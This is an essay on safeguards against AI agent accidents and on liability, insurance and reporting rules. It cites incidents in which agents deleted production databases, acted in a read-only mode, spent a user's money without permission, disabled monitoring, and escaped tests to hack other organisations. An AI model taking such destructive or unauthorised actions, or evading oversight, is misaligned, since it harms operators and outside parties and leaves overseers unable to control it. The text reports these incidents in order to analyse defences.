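Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how it works in Railway's dashboard. The system marks a volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the system restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data on the disk.

The infrastructure provider has to build the delay into its delete command, since customers can't change how that command works. The provider also has to store unwanted data for two more days, and some customers will need a way to erase personal data immediately. Railway lets customers force the immediate deletion of a project. If an agent's credential can also force immediate deletion, the delay offers little protection.

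The delay also has to cover every way of deleting the data. A customer posting as ebuka101 asked Railway within the 48 hours to restore a live environment, but learned that the deletion was final because Railway's undo covered projects and volumes but not individual environments.

*Independent backups* protect against mistakes by the host as well as the agent. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. Google's copies in another region didn't help, but the fund had a backup with a different company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024). On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's service went offline when Google Cloud blocked Railway's account. A backup on another of Railway's servers might have been unreachable that day.

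An operator can add backups at any time without anyone else's cooperation and without breaking anyone's software. The only thing a late backup can't do is recover data that is already gone. Backups also need testing. After Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's production database, Alexey Grigorev added more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of these measures changed the agent itself.

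Backups can also expire. On Replit's Core plan, customers can restore a production database to any point in the past seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. That is long enough to recover a missing table that breaks the app immediately, but not to undo a small error that nobody notices until the second week.

Ghanem includes reversibility among five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow an AI system. The others are the consequences of a mistake, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can check it and how exposed it is to attackers. By this reasoning, a reliable undo function protects data and also lets the operator supervise the agent less closely.

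### Slowing, planning and stopping

*Spending and rate limits* cap how much an agent can do in a given time. The developer, tool provider or host can count requests and refuse those over the cap. A cap would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request. It might have helped Hugging Face, whose staff found more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. A cap of 100 outgoing actions an hour across the whole test would have spread those actions across more than 170 hours, or about a week. The same cap on each agent would have been useless, since 700 agents could have taken 70,000 actions an hour between them. A cap added later interrupts customers who already exceed it, but the provider can set it high at first and lower it gradually.

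A *planning-only mode* lets a user discuss a change before the agent can make it. Replit promised one after Lemkin's loss and later launched it as Plan Mode. In the announcement, which the aggregator PulseAugur reproduces, Replit describes it as a space for outlining tasks without changing any code. The tool provider can add such a mode with little disruption because customers who don't choose it see no difference.

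A restricted mode protects a system only to the extent that it is enforced. In *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode*, a Cursor user reported that an agent had altered a database in a mode meant for questions. Nobody has confirmed the report, and the agent's apology proves little. But if a mode leaves the terminal available and relies on the model to choose harmless commands, it is just another instruction to the model. A safer design would remove the terminal or give the agent a read-only database login.

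An operator must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, by ending its process, canceling its credentials or cutting its network connection. The agent must also be unable to tamper with these controls. OpenAI could not assume this after some of its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Ghanem would leave the final authority to halt the agent with people, because a fault or an attacker may also have compromised the automatic checks.

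A person can stop an agent only if it acts slowly enough for them to intervene. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS agent within nine seconds, whereas OpenAI had days to stop the agents that were posting on their message board. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also leave a database with only some of the intended changes. Engineers can avoid this by grouping changes into transactions, which the database either completes in full or cancels. Transactions are much easier to design into a program at the start than to add once many parts of it write to the database separately.

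### What the companies changed

All four companies tightened their safeguards afterwards, and most of the changes built on something they already had.

| Company | Changes after the incident | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | Separate databases by default, better rollback and Plan Mode | Rollback that included database changes |
| **Railway** | A 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through the API, and for their backups | The same delay for volumes in the dashboard; tokens limited to one project |
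| **Cursor** | Automatic review of riskier actions as the recommended default; optional approval before reading files outside the project | A sandbox for terminal commands and a mode that asked before every action |
| **OpenAI** | Better monitoring, stronger safeguards on research systems and a framework for disclosing incidents | Monitors that it had not run on the tests |

Railway is the clearest case. Its *Changelog #0230* (2025), published thirteen months before the PocketOS deletion, announced a 48-hour delay for deleting projects and quoted pleas from customers who had deleted the wrong one. Railway later extended the delay to volumes, but only for deletions made in the dashboard. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, the same function handles immediate and delayed deletion, and one setting largely determines which happens.

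Railway extended the delay to the API within a week of an agent deleting a customer's database. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. The old design was defensible because customers' scripts relied on commands taking effect at once, but the company evidently decided that those scripts could handle a delay.

Before July 2025, Replit's customers could already keep their preview and live databases separate, and some had done so by connecting a database from another supplier. Lemkin didn't know he needed to. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and the live app would share a database. A safeguard that customers must find and set up themselves is of little use in a product aimed at beginners.

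Cursor does not present its changes as a response to PocketOS. Its engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland had already warned that a mistaken agent could delete databases, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which Cursor published on 18 February 2026. The sandbox they described limits which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach. About a third of requests on supported systems were using it at the time.

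Cursor's *Run Modes* lists the addresses that the sandbox allows by default, and Railway's is not among them. A command like the one that deleted the PocketOS volume should therefore fail inside the sandbox. The agent could then try to run it outside the sandbox, where a classifier would review it. In October, Cursor also added an option to require approval for reading files outside the project, but it is off by default. If PocketOS's token was in such a file, the agent could find it just as easily today unless someone had turned the option on.

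OpenAI had monitoring available and isolation partly in place. The disclosure framework was new. It helps other companies learn about failures but does not restrain agents.

### Is safety cheaper at the start?

Engineers have long believed that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they remain. According to the software engineer Barry Boehm's famous figures in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), correcting a requirements mistake in a large project could cost 100 times as much after delivery as while the team was still writing the requirements. Boehm and Victor Basili later put the ratio closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems.

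Much of Boehm's data came from large companies in the 1970s, when a correction could mean revising many documents, retesting by hand and sending a new version to each customer. A company like Railway can now make a correction for all its customers by updating its own servers once.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the belief that software issues take more effort to resolve the longer they remain. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose teams had recorded when they introduced and removed each issue and how long the repair took. Issues that lasted into later phases did not consistently or substantially take more effort to resolve. The teams all followed the Team Software Process, an unusually disciplined method, so less careful teams might do worse. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that adding safeguards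 late always costs 100 times more.

The study measured the time engineers spent on repairs, but not the harm a flaw does before it is fixed. Railway fixed the flaw quickly, but PocketOS's customers had already lost their Saturday. In the earlier example of a host with 50,000 customers, each year without a deletion delay saves the host $200,000 and costs its customers $500,000. Building safeguards in from the start can therefore be worthwhile even if it is no cheaper than adding them later.

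Menzies and colleagues also studied the repair of defects, whereas adding a safeguard often means changing something that works as intended. Railway's old API, for example, worked as documented, and how hard it was to change depended on how many customers had built software that relied on that behavior.

### Permissions and logs are harder to change

Permission systems are hard to tighten because the provider doesn't know why each customer needs each permission. Suppose a provider has issued 200,000 access tokens with broad permissions and wants to narrow them. It could record what every token does for a month and remove the permissions nobody used. If this is safe for 99% of tokens, it will still break something for the other 2,000, perhaps a program that runs only when a company closes its annual accounts.

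Providers often avoid this by applying the strict rule only to new tokens. That leaves their oldest customers with the least protection, and an agent might find an old, forgotten token in a file.

Changing a log format later cannot recover what the system failed to record earlier. If a server logs only an employee's name, adding an "agent" field in June will not reveal whether the employee or an agent ran a command in May. Adding a field is usually easy, but changing the meaning of an existing one is harder because security tools and billing systems may read it. If several companies record the same task, they also need a shared identifier to match their entries, and each must adopt it before an accident happens.

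By contrast, a company can add most of the other safeguards later without much disruption. Adding a delay before deletion doesn't change the delete command, and an extra backup doesn't affect the software customers have written. A company with limited time before launch should therefore settle permissions and logs first, along with any safeguard against permanent loss.

### What companies learn only from use

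Waiting to add safeguards can be reasonable when nobody knows how a system will fail. Prisma's warnings made sense while people typed the commands. Their weakness became obvious only when agents began reading the error messages and following them.

Even a well-planned safeguard needs adjustment. Betts and colleagues found that agents in Cursor's sandbox kept retrying a command that the sandbox had blocked. The engineers changed the error messages to explain the restriction and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. They also released the sandbox gradually to check that it didn't disrupt users' work. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, so the sandbox also saved users time.

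Early limits can also guard against the wrong thing. Asking before every action, which seems like the most cautious setting, produces the approval fatigue that Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. In May 2026 Cursor stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, though they can get the same behaviour from another setting. If a law had required such a mode in 2024, it might now be preserving approvals that users give out of habit.

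This argument for waiting applies to unfamiliar failures, but it is a poor reason to leave out an undo feature. People were deleting the wrong things long before AI agents existed, and Railway already had messages from users who had done so.

### Official design duties

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published Secure by Design, guidance for software makers on building security into their products. CISA wants makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about weaknesses, put senior executives in charge and make products safe with their default settings. It suggests replacing the usual "hardening guide", which tells customers how to make a product safer, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing its protections.

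Under that approach, the easiest way to create a token on Railway would have given it narrow permissions, and a customer who wanted broader ones would have had to ask for them. But the guidance is voluntary, as is the pledge CISA introduced in 2024, under which companies promise measurable progress on seven goals, including giving customers better evidence of intrusions.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in Congress on 3 September 2026. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the bill would direct NIST to write standards specifically for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover checking what agents do, testing their reliability and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also maintain a continuous, machine-readable inventory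 of their agents.

The logs and the inventory are sensible priorities, because they are hard to add later and work best when companies use the same format. But an inventory would not have saved the PocketOS database, since the company knew which agent it was running. Sabin's account mentions no requirement for a deletion delay or an independent backup.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The effect could extend beyond those contracts, because a supplier that changes its product for the government may find it easier to sell the same version to everyone. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards. Even if the bill became law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, companies might wait until early 2028 for the standards, and many will have chosen their own log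 formats by then.

Another bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. A third, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to stay able to restrict, suspend or shut down their systems. Its sponsors had a draft dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It is the only one of the three bills that would legally require developers to have a particular safeguard, and it would still let hosts such as Railway decide how their delete commands work.

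## Whether liability makes companies build safeguards early

Lawmakers can make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions, instead of requiring particular safeguards. Durbin and Hawley write in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that their bill gives developers a reason to put safety first in the design without prescribing steps. Axios similarly argues that a company that expects to pay for harm from AI agents will look for risks and build protections before release. Whether a company does this depends on how much it would lose by waiting.

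### What waiting costs

Suppose a company is about to release an agent and is considering a safeguard that would prevent one kind of accident. The safeguard would cost $1 million to add before release and $3 million to add after an accident, because by then customers would rely on the old design. Without the safeguard, there is a 30% chance of such an accident, which would cost outsiders $10 million.

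Counting everyone's losses, waiting costs 0.3 × ($3m + $10m) = $3.9 million on average, so the company ought to build the safeguard now. But the company counts only what it would pay itself:

| What the company would pay outsiders | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × $3m = $0.9m | Wait |
| The full $10m | 0.3 × ($3m + $10m) = $3.9m | Build early |
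| A tenth of the loss, $1m | 0.3 × ($3m + $1m) = $1.2m | Build early |
| $0.2m, because it has no more | 0.3 × ($3m + $0.2m) = $0.96m | Wait |

The company builds the safeguard early once it expects to pay outsiders about $333,000, or 3% of their losses. Such weak liability is enough largely because adding the safeguard later is so expensive. If the safeguard cost $1 million whether added early or late, the company would wait unless it expected to pay outsiders more than $2.3 million. Liability therefore matters most for safeguards that are easy to add later, such as Railway's deletion delay, because the company has little other reason to build them early.

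The company also acts on its own estimate of the risk, and a legal duty to pay can't correct that estimate if it is wrong. If its managers believe the chance of an accident is 5%, they will expect waiting to cost only $0.65 million even under full liability, and they will wait.

### Care, activity and companies that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead a company to take proper care, assuming that courts judge care accurately and victims sue. In the example, a company that omits a $1 million precaution against $3 million of expected harm fails the Hand test, so it would have to pay under negligence too.

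Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose the safeguard still leaves a 5% chance of the $10 million accident, an expected loss of $0.5 million, and the company expects to earn $1.3 million before paying for the safeguard. Under negligence, it spends $1 million on the safeguard, owes nothing for the remaining accidents and releases the agent for an expected profit of $0.3 million. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining accidents, so it would expect to lose $0.2 million and would not release the agent. Shavell showed that under negligence, companies can take proper care and still engage in too much risky activity. Strict liability can have the same effect on victims, because people who expect full compensation have little reason to cut back on their own risky activity.

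In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects liability to make some present uses of agents unprofitable. He discusses a German ruling in June that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier calculates that if about 10% of summaries contain mistakes and Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, it produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. The example still shows that how much a company does matters as well as how carefully it does it, because Google can reduce mistakes by improving the summaries or by showing fewer of them.

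*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines the last case in the table. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care and too many risks, because it treats a $10 million accident as a $0.2 million one. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover harm it couldn't pay for anyway. A contract that caps what a rich company owes its customers weakens its incentive to protect them in the same way. The table assumes that the company could still raise $3 million for the late safeguard. If the accident would put the company out of business, it wouldn't count the cost of that safeguard either.

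Victims may also recover only a tenth of their losses because most of them never sue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. Few people would hire a lawyer over a loss that small, even if the same fault cost a million customers $30 each. A class action or a regulator can combine small claims, but someone first has to notice the pattern.

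### Evidence from aircraft and hospitals

The evidence that liability makes products safer is less clear than the theory. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that for many widely sold products, the benefits of product liability may not justify its cost. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators set safety standards, and many victims already have insurance. They estimated that for every dollar victims receive, about another dollar goes to legal expenses. The few statistical studies they found, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not clearly show that liability had reduced accidents.

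John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, that the evidence was too thin for such a broad conclusion and that Polinsky and Shavell gave too little weight to an injured person's right to seek redress. The first point is strong, because it's hard to measure accidents that a law prevented. The second point is a reason to keep product liability even if it deters nothing.

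The argument from reputation is also stronger when the harmed party is a customer rather than a stranger. Railway knew that PocketOS could move to another host. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere.

Since 1994, US manufacturers of small aircraft have generally been free of liability for a plane once it is 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) uses this age limit to compare planes with and without manufacturer liability. The end of liability was associated with roughly 14% fewer accidents, apparently because owners and pilots became more careful when they could no longer expect to recover money from the manufacturer.

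The study is good evidence that operators respond to liability, and it supports the worry that they may become careless if developers always pay. It is much weaker evidence about built-in safeguards. The design of an 18-year-old plane is already fixed, so the study could not show whether the prospect of lawsuits had made that design safer.

Studies of hospitals differ on whether patients are harmed when liability falls. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five US states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering with states that did not change their rules. After the caps took effect, rates of avoidable hospital complications gradually rose in the five states relative to the others. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over their treatment but their families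 could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5% without measurable harm to patients.

Both results could be right, since fear of lawsuits may prompt useful precautions in some treatments and wasteful tests in others. Doctors also usually have insurance that pays the damages, which weakens the effect of any single lawsuit. None of these studies measured when companies install software safeguards, so they give reason to expect some effect on behaviour but not to predict its size.

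### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Regulators can require a safeguard without waiting for an accident. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with liability. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the available precautions. It also costs the public little when no accident happens, whereas every company has to comply with a rule even if there is never an accident. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that using both is often best.

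Developers know far more than regulators about their models, which favours liability. But an agent can do more damage than a small company can pay for, and a victim may not be able to identify whose agent it was, so there is also a case for regulation. Regulators could therefore require, as a minimum, the precautions they understand well, such as keeping a test network separate from other people's servers, while liability encourages developers to look for better ones.

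Stock trading shows how such a rule can work and how it can fail. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting started the old function, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that earlier ones had already been filled.

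While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades totaling 397 million shares. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to start on those servers too.

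The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order appears to be a mistake or would exceed a preset limit on the firm's exposure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected it to any control that would stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and Knight relied on people to notice them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

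Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it already had the incentive that full liability is meant to create. It still left out a control that would have cost a tiny fraction of that amount, probably because nobody there thought such an accident was likely. This is a serious problem for the view that making companies pay for accidents is enough to prevent them. But the rule requiring such controls had been in force for about a year and didn't prevent the accident either. The SEC could have penalised Knight earlier for lacking the control, but only by inspecting its systems and finding the gap.

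A similar rule for AI agents might require a server to check each deletion against a preset limit before carrying it out. Railway could write such a check for its own customers far more easily than a regulator could write one for every kind of software. Brokers send orders to markets in a few standard forms, while an agent can do harm through almost any command.

Some proposals in Congress would leave the details to testers. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape a sandbox. Roll Call reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, at the September Senate hearing, recommended requiring evaluations while developers are building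 models and using them internally. The timing matters because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Bessent's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration has mostly preferred liability to new rules. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold creators "liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

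Bessent was responding to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow the development of AI. Amodei wanted a narrow government waiver so that labs could hold certain conversations about safety. Bessent described this as a request for a liability exemption, but permission for competitors to talk is different from immunity for the harm their agents do. Concern about liability exemptions had a better basis in OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for harm caused by AI.

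A week later, Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident. He argued more broadly that companies warning of a catastrophe should not ask the government to take over responsibility for it, since they could slow down whenever they wanted. This is a good argument against immunity. A company that expects taxpayers or victims to bear the cost is in the first row of the table and will wait to build safeguards.

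However, refusing an exemption only preserves existing liability, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt this liability covers agents acting on their own. If nobody has to pay, the company is in the first row even without an exemption. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack other systems. That may prove too pessimistic if California or Hugging Face recovers money from OpenAI, but neither has done so yet.

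Bessent's reasoning therefore supports a law such as the CLAIM Act better than it supports leaving current law unchanged. Courts may eventually adapt old principles to agents, but developers are choosing safeguards now, and they can spend years greatly underestimating what they might owe before an appeals court ruling corrects them.

CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats want to investigate AI companies and write new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Enforcement would help in the model too, because how much a company expects to pay depends on both the chance that someone will pursue it and the size of the award.

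### An accord and a demand

On 29 September, leading AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta report that the signers committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models. It is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

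An unenforceable promise does not change the numbers in the table, but the accord might become enforceable indirectly. A court could treat its controls as evidence of what a careful developer does, much as it might use IMDA's recommendations. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the controls could also face a claim for deception. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, days after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products.

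Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies police themselves by setting up an organisation for safety and security standards. The organisation would have technical knowledge that regulators lack, but its members would have reasons to keep the standards cheap to meet.

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created to manage risks from AI. The task force faced its first major test on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form would not load, so it used the real one. The department processed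 none of the applications. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

The next day the task force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement named no penalties and no means of enforcement. Within days the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents. A company could reasonably treat the demand as a strong hint about future regulation, but it would be hard to say which law a company had broken if it didn't disclose an incident.

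### What insurers charge and require

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to build safeguards early, depending on whether the insurer can tell if the company has built them. Suppose the company in the table faces full liability and insures against the $10 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, an insurer that checks for the safeguard would charge about $3 million without it and almost nothing with it. The company would save about $3 million in premiums by spending $1 million on the safeguard.

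If the insurer can't tell who has the safeguard, it must charge every similar customer the same premium, say $1 million. The company pays that premium whatever it does, so it counts only the 30% chance of having to spend $3 million later. The expected cost of waiting is again $0.9 million, so the company waits. Shavell likewise concluded in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) that insurance preserves the incentive to take care when the premium reflects the care that policyholders take.

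Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate how often AI agents cause harm. Those claims may also be a poor guide to future ones, because a developer may replace a model every few months. Insurers can't easily spread this risk the way they spread the risk of house fires across many towns, because many customers depend on the same few models and one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

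Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to use exclusions of their own. Lack of cover gives a rich company a stronger reason to install safeguards, because it would have to pay for an accident itself, but a poor company may leave its victims unpaid.

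Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The startup AIUC, for example, combines insurance for agents with an audit against a standard it helped to write. AIUC resembles the insurer in the example that checks for the safeguard, but it also has a commercial reason to approve customers because it sells both the standard and the policy.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that requiring controls can be effective if insurers verify them. After a wave of ransomware, many insurers began asking customers to use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told its insurer, Travelers, that it used this protection throughout its systems. After an attack, Travelers discovered that it did not and sued in 2022 to cancel the policy, which the two sides then agreed to do. The requirement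 had not made the manufacturer install the control, because nobody checked until after the attack.

An insurer could, for example, require an agent's operator to give the agent narrow credentials and keep a tested backup with a second host, and could verify both before issuing a policy. A developer's training would be much harder to inspect, and Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce their customers' risks. Requiring developers to buy insurance, as Gabriel Weil proposes, would therefore be more likely to provide some money for victims than to improve safeguards.

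### Whether liability keeps accidents secret

The same liability that encourages a company to prevent an accident can encourage it to hide one. Suppose the $10 million accident has happened and only the company knows. If it reports the accident, it will have to pay the full $10 million. If it says nothing and there is a 20% chance of discovery, it expects to pay $2 million. To make silence more expensive than reporting, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million:

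0.2 × ($10m + $40m) = $10m

Secrecy would also lead other developers and operators to underestimate the risk, so they would be more likely to postpone their own safeguards.

Companies have been slow to disclose incidents even when they had little prospect of liability. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and only did so when a newspaper asked for comment.

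Reporting laws cover few of these cases. California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define reportable incidents narrowly, and according to Fischer and Presta, no agent's escape has clearly met the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report.

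A month after threatening companies that reported late, the Super Intelligence Force softened its approach. Eastland reports that on 12 November the task force's officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents, and that they worried about a "chilling effect" on information sharing.

Other accounts describe a different beneficiary. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the aim was to help providers of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think tank's newsletter, likewise describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. In the Hugging Face case, these versions would protect Hugging Face, while Eastland's would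 protect OpenAI. Protecting a victim that reports a break-in does little to weaken deterrence, but protecting the company whose agents broke in could weaken it a great deal unless the protection is narrow.

A narrow safe harbour, a legal protection for anyone who meets set conditions, could encourage a company to report accidents without removing its reason to build safeguards early. If the safe harbour cancelled the $10 million the company owes outsiders, the company would report the accident, but before the next release it would again face the situation in the first row of the table and would wait to build safeguards. If it waived only a regulator's fine, the company would still have to compensate its victims. Haykel discusses a broader exchange in which companies receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. This exchange makes sense only if the audits prevent more harm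 than the lost liability would have, and nobody has yet tested this for agents.

American aviation offers a narrower model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify, and the protection does not stop injured people from suing. NASA removes names before sharing reports, but anonymity is easier to preserve among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among half a dozen leading AI developers.

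A US law protects companies that share certain technical information about cyber threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law suits a victim sharing details of an attack better than a developer admitting that its own agent carried one out.

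Justice Department guidance issued on 3 December gives companies a further reason to report. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious programme of controls even if the programme failed, and early detection and self-reporting can show that it was working. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo also warns that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not prove on their own that a programme is effective. But leniency matters only to a company that fears prosecution, and under the same guidance an AI system's unplanned behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability.
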